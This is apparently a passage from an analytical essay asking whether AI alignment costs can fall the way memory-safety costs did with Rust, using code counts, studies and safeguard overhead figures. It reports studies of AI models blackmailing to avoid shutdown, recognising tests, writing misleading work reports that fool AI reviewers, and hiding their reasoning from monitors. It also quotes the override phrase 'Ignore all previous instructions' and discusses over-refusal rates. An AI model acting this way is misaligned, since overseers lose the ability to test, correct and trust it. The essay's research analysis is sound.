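Purchasing changed even less. In July 2024 the White House budget office asked agencies to prioritize memory-safe languages and hardware in their 2026 budgets, according to the White House's *Technical Community Convenes to Accelerate Innovation on Memory Safe Technologies* (2024). A new administration took office before that budget year began and later withdrew the government-wide requirement for security declarations. Bright Defense argues that buyers can use the list of signers to question suppliers, but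 it sells supplier reviews and gives no figures on how many buyers do this.

The agencies may still have influenced companies in ways that are hard to measure. When the White House published its 2024 report, an official said the administration hoped companies would discuss memory safety at their next board meetings, according to The Record's *After decades of memory-related software bugs, White House calls on industry*. The official said the government was acting then because switching had been difficult for 35 years but the technology to do it now existed. By this account, better tools came before the official pressure.

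### The sectors that have hardly moved

Official pressure would be most useful in industrial control, medical devices and cars, where the market has done little so far. *MISRust* (2026) compares Rust with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules used for cars and other safety-critical products. It concludes that industrial adoption of Rust is still limited, and that Rust is more likely to complement C and C++ in such products than to replace them. It lists missing tools, standards and certification as the obstacles.

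Google didn't face certification costs with Android. Before a company can sell braking software, it usually has to convince an assessor that the program and the tools that built it are trustworthy. If it switches programming languages, it needs new evidence for the compiler, new coding rules and assessors who understand them. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of teams that moved defence software to CHERI hardware, describes similar problems in that sector, where much of the code is in C and C++, certification is a key concern and "legacy-by-design" software dominates.

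There are signs of interest in memory-safe languages. Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, was among the companies that endorsed the 2024 White House report. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026) reports that more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software ranked Ada, SPARK (a version of Ada designed for mathematical proof) and Rust as the leading languages for safety and security. But the article is an advertorial, and a high ranking doesn't mean the respondents use these languages. There seem to be no comparable public figures for medical devices.

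It is also too early to expect much change. A manufacturer that redesigns each of its products every 15 years and uses a safe language only for the redesigned ones will have switched 20% of them after three years. The agencies first warned about new product lines in C and C++ only two years ago. A lack of visible change by 2026 therefore doesn't show that the pressure failed, but nobody can yet point to a sector that changed because of it.

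### How much code is memory-safe

CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024) gives the best overall count of existing code. CISA and its partners ran a line-counting tool on 172 projects that an industry working group considered critical. Of 315 million lines, 55% were in memory-unsafe languages, and 52% of the projects contained some code in those languages.

Projects varied widely around that average. The median project had only 25 lines of code in unsafe languages, but each of the ten largest was more than 26% unsafe, and four of those were more than 94% unsafe. CISA also examined the dependencies of three projects written in safe languages, and all three relied on components written in unsafe ones.

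The 55% figure is probably too high as a measure of distinct code. Two of the five largest projects, `kvm` and `linux-yocto-contrib`, are versions of the whole Linux kernel, so CISA counted most of the kernel three times. If each version has about 25 million lines, 24 million of them unsafe, leaving out the two extra versions lowers the share to about 47%. CISA also counted all Rust as safe, including unsafe blocks, which lowers the figure. It included test code too, which attackers can rarely reach.

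| Code | Date | Share in memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|
| 172 critical open-source projects | 2024 | 45% of lines |
| The same, counting Linux once | 2024 | About 53% of lines |
| Linux kernel (C, headers and Rust) | June 2026 | 0.4% of lines |
| New C, C++ and Rust code in Android 13 | 2022 | About 21% |

The Linux row uses counts from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* by sk, who found 114,347 lines of Rust and 28 million lines of C, including header files. That is five times as much Rust as in version 6.17, released in September 2025. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, LWN editor daroc (2026) gives figures for the versions in between and points out that most of one large jump came from a ready-made library that developers copied into the kernel.

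The growth figures are a better guide to current decisions than the 0.4% is. Between versions 6.17 and 6.18, before that library arrived, the kernel gained about 90,000 lines of C and 13,000 of Rust, so Rust made up about an eighth of the increase. Between 6.19 and the first test version of 7.2, its share was about 6%. These figures exclude headers and, because they are net changes, C that replaced other C, so Rust's share of all newly written kernel code is probably lower.

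Nobody seems to publish the memory-safe share of new code across the whole industry. It is probably much higher than these figures, because most modern languages other than C and C++ are already memory-safe, as Lord noted, and most business and web software uses them. Unsafe code is concentrated in large, old programs that other software depends on. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) separates projects that replaced working code, such as Bun, from Linux, Windows, Android and Git, which keep their C and add Rust beside it. Ubuntu is in the first group, since it uses Rust replacements for basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` from version 26.10. Its Rust tools have had 44 security advisories, none for memory bugs.

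### Why the dates don't prove that rules were unnecessary

Governments may have helped to create the tools, although the three programmes that the White House credited to DARPA, including TRACTOR, came too late to explain decisions that companies made before 2022. Universities did much of the older research on linear types and regions, and they depend heavily on public money. That is a good reason to reject the idea that the market did everything alone, but it isn't evidence that companies needed rules, because the research lowered the cost of safety without obliging anyone to adopt it. Mozilla, a private organisation, then paid for most of the work of turning the ideas into a usable language.

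Spyware scandals could also have frightened companies into acting. In May 2019 WhatsApp revealed that attackers had installed spyware on phones through a buffer overflow in its calling feature, and Google began adding Rust to Android later that year. The timing fits for Google, though it doesn't prove a connection. The explanation doesn't fit Mozilla, which had already been sponsoring Rust for ten years, or Amazon, whose Firecracker protects servers rather than phones. The BLASTPASS attack, which the White House cited, came in 2023, after all five decisions. Even if scandals did play a part, they put pressure on companies through their reputations, which is closer to market pressure than to a government rule.

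Public disclosure of flaws is some evidence that official pressure came first. The US government has long funded the CVE system, and without public records of flaws, Microsoft would have struggled to persuade anyone that 70% of its own were memory bugs. The system made the problem measurable years before any agency recommended a solution. But software makers took part largely by choice, and Chromium's developers found a similar share in their own bug reports. The binding disclosure laws of the time, such as US states' data breach rules, mostly required hospitals and other organizations that lost data to notify the people affected, but the company whose bug had let the thieves in usually didn't have to tell anyone.

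The strongest objection is that the early adopters were unusual. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have thousands of engineers and run much of their own software, so they bear much of the harm from their own bugs. They could also spread the cost of training and tools over a huge amount of code. Their decisions show that companies like them didn't need rules to adopt memory-safe languages, but are weak evidence about other companies.

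The record since 2022 mostly supports this objection. Car and industrial software has barely shifted to memory-safe languages, and curl dropped its Rust component for lack of interest. Ladybird is a counterexample, a small project that adopted Rust without a mandate, but it did so with AI tools in 2026, after the cost of migration had fallen sharply. Cheaper translation may bring in more small projects. It won't help a car maker much if certification is the main obstacle, unless assessors also change what they accept.

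### A comparison that could settle it

The best test would follow similar companies for several years, with only some of them under a binding requirement. Suppose a government required strong memory safety in new wireless access points but not in office network switches, which many of the same companies make. Researchers would record the share of new code written in memory-safe languages for both products, starting a few years before the rule.

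If the share rose from 10% to 45% for access points and from 10% to 30% for switches, the rule would account for about 15 of the 35 percentage points. The other 20 would probably have come anyway, from better tools and a general change of habits. But a company that had retrained its programmers for access points might use Rust in its switches too, and the comparison would then understate the rule's effect, so the researchers would need to include some companies that make only switches.

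The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will be a less useful test. It doesn't require memory safety, and most large manufacturers sell in Europe, so few similar companies will be outside it. If the number of memory bugs falls after December 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the Act, cheaper translation or the new bug-finding tools caused the drop. Cars and medical devices are exempt, but they make a poor comparison with routers because their product lives are much longer.

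Any such test needs figures from before the rule takes effect. After the Defense Department had required Ada for ten years, the National Research Council found that the department lacked consistent data to judge the policy and recommended that it start collecting some. CISA could avoid the same mistake fairly cheaply, because its 2024 count used a free tool on public code. Repeating the count every year on the same projects, with the extra copies of Linux removed, would show how quickly open-source software changes when no law requires it to.

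## Whether alignment costs can fall in the same way

Google and Amazon adopted Rust without a law requiring it because the burden of memory safety had become small enough for them. AI developers might adopt alignment methods voluntarily too, if the conditions that reduced that burden also exist in AI.

Most published comparisons of the two fields are about attackers rather than costs. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) compares memory corruption with prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into text that an AI model reads. A C program keeps its data close to the addresses that control what it does next, so a name too long for its allotted space can overwrite one of them. A language model likewise takes in its developer's instructions and a user's words as a single stretch of text. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could get OpenAI's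 leading models to drop the developer's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Williams-King and colleagues concluded that blocking such attacks one by one would keep failing, as it had in C, and that AI needed something like the move to a memory-safe language. They didn't consider what that change would cost or whether the cost would fall.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends memory-safe languages for the software that runs AI agents, but notes that these languages don't prevent prompt injection or malicious add-ons. In the discussion of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a commenter called computer security one of the best places to learn about the challenges of alignment, but said they had seen little writing that connects the two.

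Nobody seems to have argued in print that the alignment tax will fall because the cost of memory safety did. The history suggests how such an argument would go, though. It would need five premises:

- Engineers could define the unsafe behaviour exactly.
- A machine could check for it.
- The check could happen before release.
- Whoever paid for safety got much of the benefit.
- Adopters could switch a little at a time.

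### Writing down what "aligned" means

Memory safety can be defined in one sentence, and the definition is the same for a browser as for a payroll system. The commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs* adds that anyone who proves a C program correct has also proved that it has no buffer overflows, because undefined behaviour would invalidate the proof.

Alignment is defined in terms of what people want, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a model is aligned. This is a problem for the solution Williams-King and colleagues favour, in which an AI system would supply a proof that an action is harmless and a simple program would verify it. The theorem would have to refer to things like human intentions, which are difficult to formalise.

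*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who in 2021 called rejecting other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had made. Safety engineers in those fields normally start from a written specification, but the post jokes that almost nobody working on the alignment of very advanced AI has called writing one the most important task.

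Some developers have since written documents that could serve as a specification. These documents, called a "Model Spec" or "constitution", set out how a model should behave, and companies train their models to follow them (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, models read invented documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which specification they had read about. So a specification in ordinary English can change what a model does. But a machine still can't check behaviour against it, and each company writes its own.

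Rust guarantees one narrow property, memory safety, which doesn't require a full specification of good software. A Rust program can still fail in other ways, as Cloudflare's did when it took down much of the web. AI developers could similarly pick out the parts of good behaviour that are easy to define. For example, ordinary software can enforce a rule that an agent never sends a file outside the company. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* suggests restricted languages for writing an agent's tools, which would make it easier to see what permissions a tool requests and harder to hide anything else in it.

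Rules like these resemble bounds checks quite closely, and their cost may well fall in a similar way. But a model can obey every rule about files and still give its user dishonest advice.

### Training without a compiler

The Rust compiler accepts or rejects a program before anyone runs it, whereas an AI developer tests a trained model on some situations and has to guess how it will behave in the rest.

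*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the tests can be. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved on three such tests.

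| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 near-copies of the tests, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with roughly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% |

Training on near-copies improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the developer loses a way of detecting the problem while most of it remains. The advice conversations used one twenty-eighth as much data as the biggest set of near-copies, and the model trained on them did best on a broader audit. The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With enough of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to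 19%, and the benefits lasted through later training.

A few million words of carefully written conversation cost little compared with training a large model. If the right data are that cheap, and what a model learns from them carries over to new situations, the development part of the alignment tax could become very small.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, was gloomier. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results. Partway through a model's development, researchers trained it on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and on realistic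 tests the kind of document used made little difference.

The two Anthropic findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, on older models and a limited set of tests, that some training carries over much better than other training, while Lindsey described what usually happens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on documents may differ because the companies used different documents or models. But developers have no reliable way to find out whether a particular batch of training has worked, or how far. Claude Sonnet 4 even misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

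A second AI model could check the first, but the first model's writing can mislead it, whereas a persuasive comment in a Rust program has no effect on the compiler. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI models sometimes write accounts of their work that convince AI reviewers they have achieved something they haven't. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

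Engineers can make software very reliable without a cheap check, but doing so is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to get down to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. That is four bugs, where ordinary professional code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA's spending comes to $75 a line every year, while Bradley and Sastry budgeted a one-time $1 a line to move C libraries to Rust. Much of that difference exists because Rust's compiler does the checking. If AI never gets an equivalent, the cost of alignment may be closer to NASA's.

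### Tests that a model can recognise

A developer learns little from even a good test if the model behaves differently during it. Ordinary software can already do this. Williams-King and colleagues describe malware that checks for signs of a researcher's test machine, such as an unusually small disk, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. The Rust compiler avoids the problem because it analyses a program's code without running it.

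Language models may recognise tests too. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% when Anthropic tested it for misalignment, but that this was because it recognised when it was being tested. Such scores are also hard to trust because, according to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the blackmail tests. It misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

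Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes such measures in the company's auditing tool, Petri. It also reports that audits before release can catch a model that sabotages overtly. A model that sabotaged more carefully would be harder to catch.

Researchers can also look inside the model, which is how Anthropic's team studied Sonnet's awareness of the tests. Lindsey's team has made this kind of work a priority, partly because what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

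Checks for memory safety improved over time while the definition of a bug stayed the same, but one of the cheapest checks on AI models is getting weaker as the models get better. Verifying alignment could therefore cost more as models become more capable, even if the cost of alignment training falls.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Google gained from Rust directly, because it runs much of its own software and its engineers spent less time on reviews and rollbacks. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a similar case for AI. The company, which does alignment research, believes alignment work can make models more competitive, which would make the alignment tax negative.

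AE Studio's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading companies now use it mainly because it makes models much better at conversation and following instructions. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models".

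AE Studio also cites two examples from military history. American commanders first thought a light, agile fighter was impractical, but the F-16 outperformed heavier planes, so air forces around the world bought it. Precision guidance went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts after sustained investment. AE Studio therefore wants governments to use grants, computing credits or preference in contracts to reward companies that adopt good alignment methods, rather than penalise those that don't.

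A closely related argument concerns "alignment windfalls", investments that help align very advanced AI and also raise a company's profits within about a year. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, breaks research questions into small steps that people can check. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they want the transparency that makes the system safer. Companies pursue the profitable opportunities they know about, so researchers who find and publicise a windfall may change what companies do without appealing to conscience.

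Better engineering can also remove costs that people thought were unavoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) found that when further training on harmless data damaged a model's safety, the cause was often a poor choice of settings, such as the size of each training step. Developers commonly believe this damage is inevitable. Some of the slowdowns that Davis and colleagues measured in Rust were also avoidable in this way.

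The evidence for a negative tax is weaker than AE Studio's list of ten studies suggests. One study averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to recover abilities that RLHF had weakened, which reduces a positive tax rather than showing a negative one. Several others train models to check their own mathematics or reasoning, which customers would pay for anyway and which counts as alignment only in a broad sense.

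Critics of the negative-tax argument have also pointed out that alignment work can improve today's products on average while a safe version of very advanced AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Suppose human feedback costs a company $50 million a year and brings in $500 million of extra sales. Later the company can build a far more capable system for $10 billion, but making it safe would cost another $2 billion and add nothing that customers would notice. The company has profited from alignment work every year, but it still faces a 20% tax on the system that matters most.

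Another reply is that developers can keep the profitable part of a technique and drop the rest. A company using RLHF can ask its raters to reward helpful answers and ignore whether they are harmful. Rust is different because the same compiler checks prevent memory bugs and save reviewers work, so Google couldn't easily have gotten the faster reviews without the safety. A negative alignment tax would be much more likely to last if it came from a method whose commercial and safety benefits were equally hard to separate.

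In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), shares the critics' view. He thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about future ones.

A negative tax is most plausible for failures that annoy paying customers. If a coding assistant falsely claims to have finished its work, users will complain and may leave, so the developer has good reason to fix the problem. Lindsey mentions another kind of failure, in which AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. The developer suffers embarrassment and an investigation, but the victims may never have been its customers. The same externality kept many software makers from paying for memory safety, and better products don't remove it.

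### A formula for the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Robin Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of which costs should shrink as models grow. A language model represents whatever it is processing as a list of d numbers, so each possible state is a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, so that moving the model's states that way makes it behave more safely, and that each capability has its own direction. Alignment training moves the states a limited distance.

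The tax rate (τ) measures how much the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. For a single capability, τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees, τ is 0, and training can improve safety without affecting the capability. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and τ is 0.25.

Young then derives how τ depends on the size of the model:

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

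The fixed part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively may draw on the same skills, such as guessing what a reader believes, and making the model bigger wouldn't change that. The other part arises because a model has to fit many features into d dimensions, so some unrelated features overlap by accident. The term m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only in this way.

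The accidental part shrinks as the number of dimensions, d, grows. A direction's squared overlaps with d perpendicular axes always add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction therefore has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with the safety direction, and m′ random directions have an expected total of m′/d.

With τ₀ at 0.02, the formula gives these rates:

| Dimensions (d) | τ if m′ stays at 100 | τ if m′ is always a tenth of d |
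|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.12 |

Growth removes nearly all of the accidental tax in the middle column but none in the last, because there the model gains capabilities as fast as it gains room for them. Nobody knows which column is closer to real models, and AI companies build bigger models because those models can do more.

The rate also isn't a percentage loss of performance. By Young's formula, a developer who gives up no capability can still achieve √(1 − τ) of the greatest possible safety gain, which is 94% when τ is 0.12 and 98% when it is 0.03. On these invented numbers, the tax is fairly light even for the smaller model.

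The formula may explain why memory safety was such a favourable case. No useful program needs to read outside its own memory, so safety and usefulness did not inherently conflict. The cost came from checking and proving that programs behaved safely, which engineers could work on reducing. In AI alignment the two may conflict, since a chemistry model that can't help a poisoner may have to be worse at chemistry.

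Young's result assumes that safety and capabilities are straight directions in the model's space, which fits some experiments but may not hold generally. It also assumes that the accidental overlaps are random, whereas real models learn structured representations, and that training changes the model only slightly. The formula describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover people who deliberately look for the worst case. Young expects the tax for protecting against them to be higher. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so it doesn't help determine whether the developer chose the right one, which Young considers the harder problem.

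Squaring also removes the sign of the overlap, which shows whether making a model safer helps or harms its reasoning. Suppose the overlap between safety and reasoning is 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another. Moving each model one unit towards safety improves reasoning by 0.3 in the first and worsens it by 0.3 in the second, but τ is 0.09 for both. Young says a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Under Young's equation, though, the rate is 1 both when the two directions are identical, so that safety and capability rise together, and when they are opposite, so that a loss is unavoidable. Young includes a case of "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, but τ alone can't distinguish it from a conflict.

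Young suggests measuring the rate for each task across a family of models of different sizes. If the rate falls with size, the cost is an engineering problem, and if it levels off, the tradeoff is built into the task. The test also needs the sign of each overlap, because a rate that levels off could mean a lasting benefit.

### How long alignment can take

The formula leaves out time, which may matter more than performance or money. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes how well an AI system does its tasks, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is a loss on the third.

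In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI system to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system costs half as much and is twice as capable. In another scenario, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, and a delay of 100 days hardly matters. He thought that training the best available models to have human values would do well on performance and cost but would be slow to get right, so it would suit the gradual scenario much better.

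Rust was similar in that it was fast and free to use but arrived late, 27 years after the Morris worm. The delay was a disadvantage because by then the world had billions of lines of C and C++ and no cheap way to convert them. But the disadvantage wasn't permanent, as the fall in Android's memory bugs showed.

Companies also had decades to make mistakes with memory safety. When a memory bug hurts some people, the maker issues a patch and engineers learn from it. But any safety failure in a superintelligent AI could affect all of humanity, Williams-King and colleagues warn. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) argues that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong and still haven't figured out how to get along, while AI has different skills and changes much faster.

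The best reply is that AI developers have learned quickly from the small failures so far. Anthropic published its blackmail results in 2025 and a much better training method in 2026, and OpenAI took less than two years to address "Ignore all previous instructions". Both were very fast compared with the response to memory-safety bugs in C. But this reply depends on failures staying small enough to learn from.

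Whether gradual adoption works for alignment depends on how likely each unaligned system is to cause a catastrophe. When Android's programmers wrote half of their new code in a memory-safe language, they avoided roughly half of the new memory bugs. Suppose ten companies each release a powerful AI system, and each unaligned system has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 9.6%, and if five companies align their systems perfectly, it falls by about half, to 4.9%, much as Android's memory bugs did. But if each unaligned system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same five companies reduce the overall risk only from 99.9% to 97%. Voluntary adoption by the companies that find alignment cheap would then barely reduce the risk until the last few joined.

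Kokotajlo hoped for something between two extremes. If the race is too quick, nobody has time to align their systems, and if competition goes on long enough, developers who cut corners may gradually outcompete those who don't. Better engineering might shorten the 100-day delay. A rule that made every developer wait the same 100 days wouldn't shorten it, but no company would lose the race because of it.

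## What AI safety measures have cost so far

Researchers have been measuring the alignment tax since 2021. In about a year, Anthropic cut one part of it, the extra computing for one kind of safeguard, from about 24% to about 1%. But its most capable models now come with safeguards that keep ordinary users from using some abilities, and companies have started to hold models back.

### The first measurements

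Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried one of the easiest methods, putting the same 4,600-word text in front of every request to a language model. The text contained 14 invented conversations in which an AI assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. On two programming tests, the text made small models significantly worse but the two largest noticeably better. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the text.

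This fits Young's formula, in which the accidental part of the tax shrinks as models grow, but Askell and colleagues suspected that the text confused the small models. They also warned that stronger methods might still impose some tax.

The text also slowed the model, because the model had to read it every time. With a 200-word question, the model reads 24 times as much as it would without the text, unless the system stores its earlier processing. Askell and colleagues removed this delay by training models to respond as if they had already read the text. Contractors comparing the two versions preferred the one with the full text only 53% of the time.

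A stronger method was RLHF, or training on human preferences, which AE Studio uses as its best example of a negative tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from early versions of the model. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

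After training on contractors' preferences, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. The researchers called this drop an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in updates that rewarded the model for predicting the kind of text it had first learned from. The contractors liked the resulting answers just as much.

The contractors also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model needs less than 1% of the computation, so by Leike's way of counting, the performance tax was about minus 99%. But the contractors were mostly judging how well the model followed instructions, and the gains on safety were smaller. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it did no better on two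 tests of bias.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 models and found that better reasoning went with worse truthfulness among small models, while the two improved together among large ones. The size at which this changed varied between model families, and two families trained on carefully selected data never showed the tradeoff.

This is weak evidence about the alignment tax. None of the 63 models had been through alignment training, so the comparison can't measure the tax such training imposes. Askell and colleagues point out that the truthfulness test's designers built it so that larger models would do worse, so some of the conflict among small models may come from the test.

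### From 24% to about 1%

Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations with its main models and block answers that could help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. They slow responses because they run alongside the main model. They can also block harmless questions by mistake.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a first prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing to be practical. An improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is few enough that the increase could have been chance. In the research paper of the same name (2025), part of the reduction in computing came from building the classifiers on a smaller model.

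A 23.7% overhead is more than twice the rough 10% limit for memory defences. The imaginary company with 100,000 busy servers would need 23,700 more, at $118.5 million a year. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, acknowledge that the costs had limited the system's practical use and describe three successive replacements.

| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Live requests refused |
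|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, bigger one only if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, bigger classifier only if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first change made the safeguard stronger but increased the compute it needed. The other two reduced that to a small amount, and a simplified calculation shows how. If the big classifier uses three units of compute per exchange and the small one uses one, checking 100 exchanges with the big classifier takes 300 units. Having the small one check all 100 and pass the ten most suspicious to the big one takes 130.

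A probe needs even less computation, because it is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For one of Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. In their system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking. At the invented prices, that comes to 16.5 units per 100 exchanges, roughly an eighth of 130. They also report an eightfold saving from this step.

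Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1%. That is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. However, the 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% is for a different and probably cheaper model, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If Opus 4 cost five times as much per request, the new overhead on the cheaper model would be about 5%, still almost 80% lower than 23.7%.

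Anthropic's reported 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, needs more correction, because the 0.38% came from the small sample in which the increase could have been chance. Cunningham and colleagues put the older system's refusal rate on live traffic at 0.073%, so the drop was closer to a third. The two systems in between refused even fewer requests than the final one. For this narrow kind of safeguard, wrongful refusals were rare to begin with, and nearly all the improvement was in the amount of computing needed.

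The writing cost is harder to follow over time. Ouyang and colleagues needed people to write and rank answers, but Claude wrote most of the classifiers' training examples from a list of rules about what to allow. People still had to test the result. Testers spent over 3,000 hours trying to break the 2025 prototype and 1,736 hours, about ten months of full-time work for one person, on the 2026 system. A company chooses how long to test, so the lower figure doesn't show that testing now takes less work. Testing has to be repeated for new systems, much as the writing cost recurs with new code.

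Engineering reduced the computing the classifiers needed, and the final system also held up better than the older one in testing, so Anthropic didn't save money by weakening the protection. Anthropic had a reason to do this work because, under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, it may release models that could help people make such weapons only if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. No law required this, so a company that had made no such promise could have decided that the 23.7% computing overhead was too much and done without the classifiers.

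### Losses that an average can hide

Most other evidence concerns training rather than add-on safeguards, and it is less encouraging. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2025) used the name "Safety Tax" for the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. Yoon and colleagues think that losses on ordinary tasks are side effects of the training, such as forgetting, because those tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. If so, these losses may be avoidable, since Ouyang and colleagues reduced forgetting by mixing in the original kind of text.

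A newer case partly supports that. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe Snowdon, a version of the open model Qwen3.5 that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained to hold different values. It averaged 73.6 across 24 tests, compared with 73.0 for the original. It kept its reasoning ability, but some other scores changed a lot.

| Test | Original Qwen3.5 | Snowdon |
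|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 |

The average includes two tests of safety and values, which don't measure ability. Without those two and the unusually large gain on long documents, the average falls from 75.3 to 74.5. That is a small loss overall, but the loss would have been large for a law firm that wanted an agent to do legal work. The drop in robustness is more worrying, because training a model to be safer in one respect made it less safe in another. On a separate adversarial test, which the average leaves out, Snowdon's score fell from 95.9 to 78.8.

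Some losses appear only when people use a model for something its trainers didn't intend. Economists and market researchers, for example, use language models to predict what people will do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 models and their versions from before alignment training predicted 10,050 real decisions in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price. The versions without alignment training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

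In simple single-round games, the aligned models won by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues think that alignment training pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of, which is a poor guide to what someone will do when they have just been cheated and want to retaliate. "Alignment" in their study covers all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so safety training may cause only part of the effect.

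This loss grew with model size, unlike the loss Askell and colleagues found on programming tests. Researchers can avoid this loss by using the version without alignment training, but only if the developer publishes it.

### Who pays for safety training

The tax also depends on the language the user writes in. Yoon and colleagues tested four open models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, and made a second version of each by removing the internal direction that leads the model to refuse requests. They gave both versions questions that sound dangerous but aren't, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the modified version won.

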